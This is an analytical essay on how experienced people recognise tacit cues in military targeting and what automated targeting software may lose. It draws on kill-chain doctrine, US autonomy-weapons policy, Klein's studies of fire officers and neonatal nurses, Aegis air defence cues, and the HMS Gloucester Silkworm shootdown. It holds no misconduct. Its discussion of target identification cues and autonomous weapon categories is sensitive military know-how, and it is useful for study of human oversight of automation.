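# Expert recognition of tacit cues in military targeting, and what automation loses

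## Targeting decisions, automation and tacit cues

Military targeting is choosing what to attack and how. Much of it involves judging what something is from a distance and through instruments, and people with long experience sometimes reach that judgement before they can give reasons for it. Suppose an analyst is watching drone video of a walled compound that a computer program has put near the top of the day's list. The program has matched a truck in the yard to one seen at a weapons store, a phone of interest was inside overnight, and men have been carrying long crates through the gate. The compound meets every item on the checklist, but the analyst has watched compounds like this one for two years and doesn't believe it is a weapons store. When her supervisor asks why, she can only say that it looks wrong.

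The supervisor has no quick way to tell whether she is right or just tired. If the program had sent the compound straight to an officer who approves strikes from a written summary, quite possibly nobody would have had the doubt at all.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), which sets out targeting doctrine for all the American services, defines a target as "an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary" and that a commander might act against. Whether the compound is a target therefore depends on its function, but a camera records only its appearance. A person or a program has to infer the function from the appearance, and the analyst distrusts that inference.

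### The kill chain

The kill chain is the sequence from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. The usual names for its steps go back to an October 1996 speech in which General Ronald Fogleman, then the US Air Force's chief of staff, predicted that it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target" anything that moves on the Earth's surface. "Engage" and "assess" came later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000). The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* describes what people decide at each of the six steps.

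Finding means detecting something that might be a target. Commanders set the criteria beforehand by choosing priorities and naming areas to watch, and the Air Force tells them to anticipate what a sensor will collect rather than ask for "unfocused detection". This is sensible with few sensors and a lot of ground to cover, but it also means that staff have partly settled what is worth noticing before anyone looks at a screen. The compound enters the process at this step because its truck met a criterion.

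At the fix step, staff turn more sensors on a possible target, combine the data, and decide exactly where it is and whether it is worth attacking. Identification can go through three levels: whether the target is friendly, hostile or neutral, what type of aircraft or vehicle it is, and, where anyone can tell, its intent. Staff might read intent from the way a track moves in relation to their own forces. Experience presumably helps most, and instruments least, in judging intent.

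Tracking means following the target continuously, so that the weapon hits what the staff identified. If the sensors lose the target, staff have to fix it again and perhaps find it again. Analysts can also use recorded data to trace a vehicle back to where it set out.

The target step is often the longest. Staff choose the effect they want and the weapon to produce it, estimate the harm to civilians, and check the plan against the law of war, the rules of engagement (the orders that limit when forces may fire) and the list of places they must not strike. They also validate the target by checking whether striking it still serves the commander's objectives and whether its location is correct. Then they obtain approval.

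To engage, staff confirm that the target is hostile and send the order to the weapon's operator, who must receive and understand it. To assess, they compare the result with the effect they wanted and decide whether to attack again. A destroyed building can pass that comparison even if staff misidentified it, so assessment won't necessarily expose the mistake.

In practice the steps overlap. The crew of an armed drone can find and fix a target at almost the same moment and may then strike it without a lengthy approval. In the formal process, however, the question of identity comes up at the fix step and again at the engage step, with validation in between. This gives the analyst several chances to raise her doubt, though others may not have time to hear it.

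### Seconds, minutes and days

Air defence allows the least time for targeting decisions. A missile flying at about the speed of sound covers ten kilometres in half a minute, and in that time a ship's crew has to detect it, decide that it is hostile and fire. The crew seldom sees the object itself and works instead from a track, a moving symbol with a position, height and speed that a computer has assembled from radar returns, perhaps along with a reply from an electronic identification system. Because people can be too slow for this, the Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons allowed supervised weapons to select and attack targets themselves when defending crewed bases, ships and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", though not to select human beings as targets. Under the 2023 version, Breaking Defense reported, systems that protect uncrewed vehicles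 no longer need a senior-level review, so long as they target equipment and not people.

Staff may have anything from minutes to days to prepare a strike on a ground target. Deliberate targeting covers targets that planners know about in advance. The U.S. Air Force normally plans these strikes 72 to 96 hours ahead and issues a tasking order for each 24-hour period, with about five orders in various stages at once. Staff may watch a building for a long time under this system and treat it as a target only when a particular person or piece of equipment arrives. Dynamic targeting covers targets that turn up during the current day, and staff may have to finish the whole targeting process in minutes.

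The Air Force maintains that the two differ in timing but that the steps are substantively the same. It also concedes that compressing the decision adds risk, because people have less time to coordinate. Airmen are told to judge how much risk is acceptable from the commander's guidance, the rules of engagement and "their own experience". The official procedure therefore leaves room for experience, without much explanation of what experience contributes.

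The time available determines how far someone can investigate a doubt about a target. An analyst with two days can check it by asking for another drone pass or a report from someone who knows the street. A crew with twenty seconds has little to go on besides the doubt itself, and waiting is also dangerous because the track may well be a missile.

### Degrees of automation

Software automates different amounts of the kill chain. Some software only organizes data by combining sensor feeds, drawing the map and labeling vehicles in video, and people interpret the results. Other software, such as the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, also proposes and ranks targets, and a person (hereafter "the approver") accepts or rejects each one. Some weapons select and attack targets without approval. The term "automated targeting system" covers any software that detects, identifies, ranks or proposes targets,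 whether or not a person approves the strike.

US policy classifies weapons by who selects the target. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further operator input. This category includes operator-supervised weapons, which act on their own while a person watches and can stop them. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. It may still acquire, track and identify potential targets, alert the operator to them, prioritize the selected ones and time the shot. Academic writers more often refer to a human "in the loop", who must approve, and a human "on the loop", who can intervene. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) roughly matches these terms to the semi-autonomous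 and operator-supervised categories.

These categories are harder to apply in the field, partly because policy often allows a weapon less autonomy than its engineering does. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out an entire mission alone, and the company has marketed it with an operator "on the loop". Yet the operator still makes the final decision on each target, according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive. Experts also disagree about whether autonomous weapons already exist. Just Security counts Russia's V2U, an attack drone that Ukrainian intelligence described in 2025, as a working autonomous weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, published in 2026 by the Washington research institute CSIS, places the V2U closest to full autonomy but holds that nobody has yet fielded a weapon that is fully autonomous from end to end.

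For tacit cues, the important boundary is between software that sorts information and software that proposes targets. On a plain reading of the directive, an officer who accepts the compound at the top of a list has selected it, and the system counts as semi-autonomous, even if the officer knows little about how the compound got there. The directive therefore settles who decides without settling what that person has seen. CSIS makes a related complaint that people still apply the definition to the drone or the missile, although the choice of target is moving into the software that commands them. CSIS would count such software as a weapon system in its own right once it can select and engage targets without an operator. It made this argument after the White House ordered the Pentagon in June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days.

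A person's judgement in selecting a target can also become outdated before the weapons arrive. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover, which raises the question of whether the swarm may hunt them one by one. Under the directive, a general class, such as every tank of a certain model, is not a specific target group, but it is unclear whether the remnants of a particular formation still are one.

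### Knowing more than one can tell

The standard source for the idea that people rely on knowledge they can't state is *The Tacit Dimension* by Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. He started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". In his best-known example, we can pick out a familiar face among a million but usually can't explain how. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, gave the example of riding a bicycle, which people can do without being able to describe how they keep their balance.

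Polanyi also offered an explanation for why people can't put these cues into words. When someone recognises a face, they attend to the face as a whole and rely on the eyes, the jaw and the set of the mouth to see it. We can describe what we attend to, but Polanyi wrote that we are "uncertain, or entirely ignorant" of the clues we merely rely on. If we focus wholly on one of those details, we lose what it meant as part of the whole, much as a common word can start to look misspelt when we stare at it. The supervisor who asks the analyst for her reasons is asking her to shift her attention from the compound as a whole to its parts.

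A tacit cue is a feature of a situation that guides an expert's judgement although the expert cannot readily name it. The word "readily" is needed because some clues come to mind as soon as a person looks for them, others only vaguely, and some perhaps never. The cue may be that the men at the compound handle the crates too casually for crates of weapons, or that nobody is watching the road. The unwatched road would be an anomaly, a departure from what an expert or a program expects in a situation of that kind. Absences like this are awkward to report because there is nothing on the screen to point at.

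Whether a cue is hard to put into words and whether anyone recorded it are separate questions that are easily confused. The casual way the men carry the crates may be hard to describe, but it is in the video, where another analyst, or in principle a program, could pick it up. Suppose instead that a neighbour knows the compound belongs to a carpenter. The neighbour could easily say so, but no sensor or database holds that fact. The cues most easily lost are both hard to describe and unrecorded, such as the feel of a street that has gone quiet, which a patrol on foot may sense but an overhead camera cannot record.

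On the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, in February 2026, a cruise missile struck a primary school in the town of Minab, fewer than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The school had once stood inside the military perimeter. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that a wall had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016. The wall is an ordinary fact that anyone could have written down, not a tacit cue. If a target file lacks such a fact, the remedy is better records and checking, but a cue that is hard to put into words needs a different remedy, if one exists.

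### What it takes for a doubt to be worth having

Stories about hunches tend to be about the ones that came true. Judging hunches fairly requires three quantities. The base rate is the share of proposed targets that are unsound. The hit rate is the share of unsound targets that someone flags. The false alarm rate is the share of sound targets that someone flags.

A hypothetical example shows how the base rate, hit rate and false alarm rate interact. Suppose a program proposes 1,000 targets and 20 of them are mistakes, a base rate of 2 per cent. An analyst with a hit rate of 80 per cent doubts 16 of the 20. If her false alarm rate is 10 per cent, she also doubts 98 of the 980 sound targets, so only about one in seven of her 114 doubts is right. A commander who remembers the 98 false alarms might well stop listening to her. Yet a second look at those 114 targets would give staff the chance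 to catch four fifths of the mistakes while re-examining about a ninth of the list. That is well worth doing if a second look takes an hour of drone time, but not if the delay means losing the ship.

So a few striking anecdotes can't settle whether automation loses anything that matters. The question has four parts.

1. Do experts use such cues? An operator might recognise a situation through features that never reach words, as the recognition-primed decision model holds. The operator might also have followed an ordinary rule, or guessed, and supplied the story of a hunch afterwards.

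2. Are the cues valid? A feeling of wrongness is useful only if it goes with unsound targets more often than with sound ones. If it doesn't, a system that leaves it out has lost nothing and may have gained.

3. Does automation drop them? A cue could vanish because no sensor captured it, because software discarded it on the way to a ranked list, or because the approver never sees the scene. It could also survive. A program trained on enough video might respond to the same features as the analyst, with no more ability to name them than she has.

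4. Can anything restore them? The candidates are a person with the time and the material to look again, and software that registers more of what experienced people notice. Either would have to catch unsound targets without raising so many false alarms that staff learn to ignore it.

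## How experts recognise a situation and notice that something is wrong

Much of the research on expert recognition under pressure began with fire officers. In 1985 the US Army hired Klein Associates, a psychology firm, to study how experienced people make decisions when they have almost no time and lives are at stake. Its founder, Gary Klein, and two colleagues chose to study fireground commanders, the officers who direct crews and equipment at a fire. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) reported that the commanders usually considered only one option and rarely felt that they had decided anything. The researchers had expected them to save time by comparing only two options, and had thought even that was a radical idea.

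ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* recounts that the first chief Klein interviewed said he didn't make decisions and just followed protocol. When Klein asked to see the protocol, the chief admitted that nobody had written it down. ShadowBox trains people in the skills the research describes.

### What the fire officers did

Klein and colleagues interviewed 26 officers with 12 to 37 years of experience, 23 on average. They asked for difficult or unusual incidents, because those were the most likely to make a commander think hard about a choice. The officers described 32 incidents, nearly all of them fires. The researchers then divided these into 156 decision points, moments when the officer could have acted differently.

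At 127 of these points, or 81 per cent, the officer recognised a familiar kind of situation and took the action that went with it. Officers compared options at 18 points, just under 12 per cent, and had to invent a course of action at the other 11. They estimated that they spent less than a minute on 78 per cent of the decisions.

The fire officers seldom thought of a particular earlier fire. The researchers asked specifically about such cases and found only three. In one, an officer saw a billboard above a burning apartment building, remembered another billboard that had fallen off a roof, and moved the crowd back. The officers had seen so many house fires that the individual fires had apparently merged into a general type, which the researchers called a prototype.

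In one case, an oil tank ruptured and ignited at a rural pumping station, and the local fire chiefs had never seen anything like it. They argued over what to do, took the third day off to plan, and needed a week to contain the fire. One recalled that "our heads were like stone". Consultants who had fought fires of that size saw at once what to do. This is consistent with recognition depending on experience, but inexperience may not be the only reason the chiefs deliberated. The fire also moved more slowly than the other fires and involved several departments, and groups may deliberate more than individuals do.

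### From cue to action

Klein and colleagues called their explanation the recognition-primed decision model. In this model, the expert recognises a situation as typical, chooses the action that goes with it and checks that action by imagining it carried out.

The expert first matches cues to a remembered type of situation. In the later version of the model that ShadowBox Training describes, this match gives the expert the cues that matter, expectations about what will happen, plausible goals, and a typical action. If events then contradict the expectations, the expert looks for more information and reassesses the situation.

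All four appear in one of the fireground incidents. An officer investigating a suspected basement fire in an apartment building found flames climbing a laundry chute. He recognised a fire travelling up a vertical shaft, for which the typical action is to attack from above, so he sent a hose to the second floor. His goal was to put the fire out, and he expected to contain it. The important cue was the height of the flames. He then found that they had passed the third floor, and saw smoke coming from the eaves at the front of the building. He pictured the fire reaching the fourth-floor ceiling and spreading along the hall. His goal changed to getting people out, so he called for more crews and told them to keep the front stairs clear, which had hardly mattered to him until then.

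Once an action comes to mind, the expert may check it by mental simulation, imagining how it would go in this particular place. If the action works, the expert does it. If it nearly works, the expert changes it, and if it fails, the expert considers the next most typical action. The expert never needs to compare several options with each other.

A highway rescue illustrates this second stage. A semi-conscious woman was hanging face down on the supports of a road sign, with two firefighters holding her arms and legs. The commander took less than a minute to decide how to secure her. He first considered the standard harness, which fastens from the front. He imagined turning her over to attach it, saw that this would endanger her and the crew, and judged that fastening it from behind would strain her back. Tests the next day showed that he was right. He rejected a second kind of strap for similar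 reasons, could not think of a simple way to adapt it, and settled on a ladder belt, which firefighters wear to clip themselves to a ladder.

Firefighters wear ladder belts over thick coats, and the woman was slender, so she slipped out of the belt and fell, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander realised only afterwards that he could have used a plain rope. He had correctly rejected two bad ideas by mental simulation, but he couldn't simulate an option that never came to mind, and he had apparently not pictured how loosely the belt would fit.

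### The cues on the checklist

To record what commanders were responding to, Klein and colleagues drew up a checklist with nine headings.

| Heading | Cues and considerations |
|---|---|
| Problem | Colour, amount and toxicity of smoke; amount and location of fire; explosion potential; chemicals; rate of change |
| Structure | Type of building or vehicle; materials; special architectural features; age |
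| Problem and structure together | Seat of the fire; where it could move |
| Weather | Temperature; moisture; speed and direction of wind |
| Risk to life | Direct signs of people in danger; known potential risks; elderly, disabled or other special groups |
| Risk to firefighters | (no subdivisions) |
| Nature of the attack | Progress; hindrances |
| Resources | What is available; what the crew needs; special needs |
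| Goals | Search and rescue; fire control; protecting property |

Most of these headings would be familiar to a trainee, but judging the cues under them takes experience. At a fire in a plastics factory, firefighters on the roof reported that one section felt spongy. The commander climbed up to check, because any roof can feel spongy to inexperienced people. He agreed that it was spongy, ordered everyone off, and concluded that the fire was larger than he had thought and probably right beneath them. The researchers could find no way to describe the feel of a spongy roof to someone who had never walked on one.

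Several headings also require comparing cues with each other, or one moment with the next. The commander can learn little from "progress" without knowing how much progress the water should have made by now. A form could accurately record the smoke, the building and the position of the hose and still omit these comparisons.

### Noticing what fails to happen

The plastics factory fire also shows how expectations help experts notice that something is wrong. When water reaches the seat of a fire, the smoke should turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. The commander had hoses on what he took to be the source and waited for the change. After about half a minute without white smoke, he began to worry that he didn't know where the fire was. Anybody could see the smoke, but only someone who expected it to turn white by a certain time would recognise the lack of change as a warning.

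The best-known case from this research is in Klein's 1998 book *Sources of Power*, where a lieutenant leads his crew out of a burning house just before the floor collapses. The 1988 report appears to describe the same fire, although the officer there is a captain. He and his men were spraying water on flames at the back of the house, but it wasn't having the effect he expected. The room was also unusually hot and quiet. He had no idea what was happening, but he ordered his men out. The floor then collapsed because the main fire was in the basement, where nobody had thought to look.

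The captain put his decision down to a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues proposed that he had matched the scene to an ordinary fire in a back room and noticed that it didn't fit. Water should cool a fire like that, and a fire that hot should be noisy. This room was hot and quiet, and water didn't cool it. A basement fire explains all three, but the captain hadn't worked that out. He knew only that his understanding of the fire was wrong, and that was reason enough to leave. The analyst watching the compound is in a similar position if she doubts that it is a weapons store without knowing what else it might be.

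This story may be unreliable, because the captain told it ten years after the fire and the report gives two versions. In the summary, he and his crew get out and the floor collapses within a minute. In the longer account, his men tell him that a firefighter is missing, and the captain stays behind to find him, although he had sent the firefighter outside to rest a few minutes earlier. The captain is at a window when the floor of the next room gives way, and he jumps out. Both versions include the heat, the quiet and the water's lack of effect, so the cues may be more reliable than the sequence of events. But the captain already knew about the basement when he told the story, and may have remembered best the details that fitted that explanation.

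How tacit these cues were is also debatable. Any firefighter could cite a room that stays hot under a stream of water as a reason to get out. The captain could name all three cues by the time of the interview. In the house, he apparently lacked the time or the occasion to put them together in words.

The researchers counted such mismatches at only three of the 156 decision points in the fireground study, so it offers much more evidence about matching than about anomalies. Klein, Pliske and colleagues (1999) studied anomalies more directly, using 52 incidents in which people detected a problem and additional interviews with surgeons and wildland firefighters, and again emphasised the role of expertise. Klein's group later concluded that the incidents it had reviewed didn't fit an older theory, which held that people become concerned once enough discrepancies accumulate to cross a threshold.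 The signs were often subtle, and whether something counted as a discrepancy depended on a person's experience and how they already understood the situation.

### The critical decision method

The fireground interviews grew into a general technique called the critical decision method. *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988) describes it as a way to get at knowledge that manuals and lists of rules leave out. It builds on psychologist John Flanagan's critical incident technique, published in 1954, in which people recount specific events from their work.

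In the fireground version, an officer first told the story of one demanding incident from beginning to end, with as little interruption as possible. The interviewer then built a timeline and went back over it with the officer, asking at each decision point what the officer had known and how, what the objective was, what else the officer had considered, and how a less experienced person might have gone wrong. An interview took about two hours. From the answers, researchers could list the critical cues and trace how the officer's understanding changed during the incident.

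Asking experts about novices is probably the most useful part of the interview for finding tacit cues. An expert may find nothing remarkable in sending a hose through the front door. When pressed, one commander explained that spraying from the back of the house would have driven the fire further in, and complained that people who should know better sprayed from the back too often.

The method relies on officers' memories, which is an obvious weakness. A little over a third of the fireground incidents had happened within the previous three months, but 13 of the 32 were more than a year old. The researchers also had to infer a good deal, because officers rarely saw themselves as choosing. Interviewers therefore looked for alternatives, sometimes by suggesting options that a novice might be "foolish enough to consider". This means the researchers partly constructed the 156 decision points on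 which the percentages are based. Analysing one incident took three to seven hours, and the team had no formal test of whether two people would analyse it in the same way.

It is also hard to choose which experts to interview. Klein and MacGregor noted that senior people are often too busy to take part, that rank and years of service are imperfect guides to ability, and that less talkative people may avoid interviews even when they are the best qualified. This last problem is particularly relevant to tacit cues, because the people who know the most about them may be bad at describing them.

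A deeper objection is that people may not know what influenced them. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued this in 1977, citing experiments in which people seemed largely unaware of how certain stimuli had affected their responses. Klein and colleagues replied that they had asked officers to recreate what they were seeing, hearing and thinking, and had never simply asked why. They had also looked first for rules and calculations, and considered other explanations only after finding none. When interviewers suggested options, officers firmly denied having considered them.

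The interviews are fairly good evidence for the main finding, that officers acted without comparing options, because the interviewers were looking for the opposite. They are weaker evidence of which cues the officers used, since an officer could correctly recall that he never compared two options but be wrong about which feature of the fire made him act. The researchers treated the interviews as a source of hypotheses and wrote that "we do not present our data as firm evidence supporting our model".

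The researchers also did not measure how often the commanders were right. They studied how officers decided, and noticed some errors of judgement but did not count them. The 81 per cent figure is the share of decisions that officers made by recognition, not a success rate. It can't be turned into a hit rate or a false alarm rate for their hunches, because that would require a record of every occasion on which an officer felt uneasy, including those when nothing was wrong.

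### Nurses and newborn infections

Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter applied the method in 1993 to nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit. The nurses could detect that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* summarised these results in 2009. Daniel Kahneman, known for documenting the errors of intuition, wrote the article with Klein to find out where they disagreed.

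The interviewers took the nurses back through specific cases and identified a range of cues and patterns. Some had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. This is better evidence for tacit cues than the house fire, because a nurse reciting a textbook or applying what she knew about sick adults would not have produced that list. In one case, two nurses, one of them experienced but new to newborn care, assessed the same signs in the same baby and reached different judgements.

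A follow-up study confirmed the findings with nurses at a different hospital, and Klein Associates turned the cues into a training programme. So when an expert can't readily name a cue, an interviewer may, with patience, be able to help her name it, and other people may then be able to learn it.

Interviews about remembered cases can identify cues, but they can't show how well those cues work, because they don't establish how many healthy babies a nurse would also have suspected. Militello (1995), who also worked at Klein's firm, partly addressed this gap in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, a study of necrotising enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease of newborns. Militello asked each nurse for a case in which she had correctly suspected the disease, one in which she had wrongly suspected it, and one in which she had missed the early signs. Two people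 separately coded a fifth of the material and agreed closely on which cues the nurses had mentioned, but much less closely on what the nurses had done.

The disease affected between 1 and 8 per cent of babies in intensive care, but almost every baby was likely to show each of the early signs at some point. A nurse who raised the alarm at every swollen belly would mostly be wrong. The nurses judged a sign against that baby's own history and watched for others. One or two early signs from the gut, such as a growing girth or blood in the stool, made them mildly suspicious. If signs of infection then appeared, such as a change in colour or activity, they would usually call a doctor or the charge nurse. Textbooks often listed the signs without separating early ones from late ones. One of the cues was the "look of the baby", which nobody had broken down further, even in a careful interview.

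Militello expected the 14 expert nurses to assess babies differently from the 5 newer ones, but found few differences. The newer nurses all had at least two years in nursing, which may be long enough to learn the pattern, and a group of five is too small to show reliably whether the two groups differed. Militello also asked about wrong hunches and missed cases, but used them to map the cues and didn't calculate how often the nurses were right.

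### Recognition in people and machines

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon gave the standard account of what happens in such cases. A cue in the situation gives the expert access to information in memory, and that information provides the answer. "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition," Simon wrote in 1992. The idea grew out of work on chess masters. Simon and William Chase estimated that masters can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns on the board.

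Kahneman and Klein both accepted this definition, partly because it removes the mystery from intuition. A nurse recognises that a baby is gravely ill much as people notice that a friend looks tired, or as a child tells a dog from a cat. The child can't list the features that make something a dog, but those features exist. Skilled intuition must likewise rest on cues that somebody could in principle specify, even if the expert can't. The definition doesn't settle whether those cues are reliable or whether the expert has had a fair chance to learn them.

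If Simon was right, machines don't lack a special faculty of intuition. A program that has learned to recognise trucks from thousands of pictures also goes from cue to answer without giving reasons, and software that looks for early signs of infection in newborns' heart rates already does part of what the nurses did. That a computer can't have a gut feeling is therefore a poor argument against automated targeting. A better argument would identify a cue that the computer doesn't receive or has never learned to connect with the right answer. The captain in the house fire habitually left the ear flaps of his mask open, which let him feel the heat and hear the quiet. A program working from video of that room would have received neither cue, however good it was at recognising fires.

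Recognition in Klein's model also includes expectancies, which a program that only measures resemblance doesn't have. It might rate the compound as a likely weapons store and miss the unwatched road. Engineers can build programs that predict what should come next and flag departures from it, but these programs still have to separate the departures that matter from the many that don't, as the nurses did when they waited for a second kind of sign.

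Kahneman and Klein listed several conditions for using an algorithm in place of human judgement, including confidence that it has the right variables, a large enough body of similar cases, and a reliable measure of the outcome. The first matters less for a program that learns directly from video or sound, since nobody has to name a cue to enter it. The other two are harder to avoid. Mismatches that reveal a problem are rare, so there are few cases to learn from, and someone has to find out afterwards what was really there. The fire crew learned about the basement almost immediately, but staff who order a strike on the compound may never learn what was in it, in which case neither the analyst nor the program can learn from the result.

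## The cues military operators use

Air defence officers on a warship work from tracks on a screen, so they have less information than fire officers, but their cues are easier to list. The US Navy had good reason to try to list them after 1988, when the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down.

### What Aegis officers go by

Aegis is the US Navy's system for tracking aircraft and missiles by radar and directing weapons at them. Kaempf, Miller and Wolf (1993), in *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center*, applied the critical decision method to the officers who run air defence on Aegis cruisers. They interviewed 31 experienced people and collected 14 incidents that reflected real problems in the fleet. Officers made 183 decisions in these incidents, 103 about what was happening and 80 about how to respond.

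Analysts then coded how the officers had reached the 103 assessments. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) reports that about 87 per cent came from feature matching, in which the officer recognises the features of a situation met before. The other 13 per cent came from story generation, in which an officer who can't place the situation looks for an explanation that would connect the facts. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) gives the figures as 87 and 12 per cent and applies them to "information transactions", which sounds more like a count of messages. Both papers probably describe the same 103 assessments, since 90 and 13 out of 103 are 87.4 and 12.6 per cent.

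When an aircraft flies towards the ship and does not answer radio warnings, an officer might need a story to explain the pilot's behaviour. The pilot may be attacking, trying to harass the crew, or flying without a radio that can receive the warnings. All three stories fit the same track, so the officer has to decide which is most coherent.

Kaempf and colleagues found that once officers had decided what they were facing, they compared options in only 5 per cent of their decisions about how to act, less than half the share among the fire officers. However, most of these actions were fairly modest. Officers intended only 20 of the 80 to settle the incident. They took another 24 to improve their tactical position, 22 to manage resources and 14 to get more information.

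Hutchins and colleagues estimate that an officer with complete information would use about twelve variables to identify an aircraft and infer its intent. Two or three are seldom enough, because each variable has a wide range of values that fit both a threat and an innocent flight.

| Cue | What makes officers more suspicious | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Flying below 10,000 feet | Many aircraft fly between 10,000 and 20,000 feet, where height is little help |
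| Speed | Slowing down at low altitude, perhaps to aim better | Pilots slow down for other reasons |
| Course | Heading for the ship, and turning when the ship turns | The pilot may only want to watch or harass the crew |
| Origin | Coming from a hostile country | Hostile and neutral countries may be close together and fly similar aircraft |
| Radar emissions | Using a radar that attack aircraft carry | Harmless aircraft may carry the same radar |
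| Response to warnings | No reply and no change of course | The aircraft may have no radio that can receive the warning |

Many of these cues are more informative when they change. To tell whether contact 7022 was descending, an officer using an early 1990s display had to remember that it had been at 14,000 feet a minute earlier and compare that with the 10,000 feet now on the screen. The officer might be doing the same for three or four other contacts in the same minute, and in the Persian Gulf there could be another 120 to 180 ordinary ships and aircraft. Experienced officers made mistakes under this load. In simulator tests that Morrison and colleagues describe, they recalled track 7033 as 7003, mixed up climbing and descending aircraft, and attached events to the wrong track. The Navy's researchers responded by designing displays that drew an aircraft's recent history.

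An officer can also create a cue by acting and watching how an aircraft responds. Hutchins and Kowalski (1993), in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, give the example of turning the ship. If the aircraft also turns to keep pointing at the ship, it is more likely to be hostile. If it carries on as before, it is probably there for another reason. The crew might also fire a flare, or aim the radar that guides their missiles at the aircraft, and see how the pilot reacts. In ten preliminary sessions in an Aegis simulator, only one team turned the ship. A few used the missile radar, mostly because they were about to shoot.

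Observers of those sessions counted 148 errors. The most common was losing track of the overall picture (33 cases), and in another 21 cases someone failed to act on a message from the team. Unfamiliar consoles presumably caused some of the errors, since Hutchins and Kowalski saw crews improve from one scenario to the next and attributed a few types of error to the artificial setting.

None of the six cues in the table is tacit in itself. An officer can read altitude off a screen and explain why it matters. But officers may be unable to state how they weigh a dozen readings against each other, or what ordinary traffic looks like on a given stretch of water at a given time of day. So the 87 per cent measures how often officers relied on resemblance, some of which they could doubtless have put into words. Like the fire officers' 81 per cent, it isn't a success rate.

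### HMS Gloucester

The best-known case of a tacit cue in air defence comes from the end of the Gulf War in February 1991. The British destroyer HMS Gloucester was about 20 miles off Kuwait, protecting a group of ships that included the battleship USS Missouri. At about five in the morning, a radar track appeared off the coast. Lieutenant Commander Michael Riley, who ran the ship's air defence, believed almost at once that it was an Iraqi Silkworm missile and not an American A-6 bomber returning from a mission. "I believed I had one minute left to live," he said later. The Gloucester shot it down, and it turned out to be a Silkworm. Klein (1998) presents the case as a mystery in *Sources of Power* because neither Riley nor the experts who studied the radar recording could explain how he had known.

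A Silkworm missile looks about as big as an A-6 on radar and flies at about the same speed, 600 to 650 knots. The allies knew where the launchers were, but returning A-6 pilots had been taking a shortcut directly over them. Most of those pilots kept their own radar off to avoid detection. Many were also slow to switch their electronic identification back on after leaving enemy territory, so a track that didn't answer an identification signal could easily be friendly.

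The remaining cue was altitude, since a Silkworm flies at about 1,000 feet and the A-6s came back at 2,000 to 3,000. But the radars that searched for new tracks couldn't measure height, and the one that could needed about 30 seconds after somebody had pointed it at a track. The weapons director failed twice to enter the track number, first because it had just changed and then because he swapped two digits. Riley gave the order to fire only after the height came through, about 44 seconds after the incident began. An Associated Press report from the time, which the naval history blog Last Stand on Zombie Island quotes, also puts the launch less than 50 seconds after detection.

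Riley had made up his mind long before that, by his own estimate within five seconds. Because no instrument had given him grounds for the judgment, he had come to believe it was extrasensory perception. Klein met him in 1993, at a workshop where British defence researchers were practising interview methods on naval officers. A-6s flew at a constant speed, but when the interviewers pressed Riley on what he had noticed, he said the track seemed to be accelerating, almost imperceptibly, as it came off the coast.

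After Riley had left, the interviewers realised that he couldn't have seen the track accelerate. The radar swept about once every four seconds, so he had seen at most two positions by the time he was sure, and it takes at least three to see acceleration. They also checked the recording, which showed that the track had covered the same distance between every pair of sweeps.

Rob Ellis of Britain's Defence Research Agency eventually worked out what Riley might have seen. Near the coast, echoes from the land hide low-flying objects from the radar, and the lower the object, the longer it stays hidden. An A-6 at 3,000 feet might show up on the second sweep after crossing the coast, and a Silkworm at 1,000 feet only on the third. At 600 to 650 knots, an object travels roughly 1.3 kilometres between sweeps. Riley was used to A-6s, so if the first blip appeared 1.3 kilometres further out than usual,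 the object would have seemed to leave the coast very fast. On this account, he detected the missile's low height but perceived it as high speed. Riley agreed that this might be the answer.

If Ellis was right, Riley relied on a real cue but mistook it for acceleration. A programmer who relied on his account would have written software to detect acceleration, and it would have found none. The position of the first blip was in the radar data, and a program could measure it easily once somebody knew that it mattered. It may have mattered only for that type of radar at about that distance from that coast. An officer on another ship might have needed a different cue, or had none.

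One success can't prove much, though, and this one is less clear-cut than it looks. Ellis's explanation is a good guess made after the event. A proper test would measure where A-6s first appeared on other recordings, then show officers a mix of A-6 and Silkworm tracks without telling them which was which.

Riley was also expecting an attack. Coalition troops would soon overrun the missile site, the Missouri had been shelling the coast, and helicopters had just staged a mock assault. He had put himself in the Iraqi missile crew's place and concluded that they had to fire soon or lose the chance. He warned his own crew perhaps an hour beforehand, and again at about 4.55. Someone expecting an attack might have been just as certain that an A-6 was a missile. Riley's reasoning was good, and arguably a kind of expertise, but it is different from recognising a missile from its radar blip.

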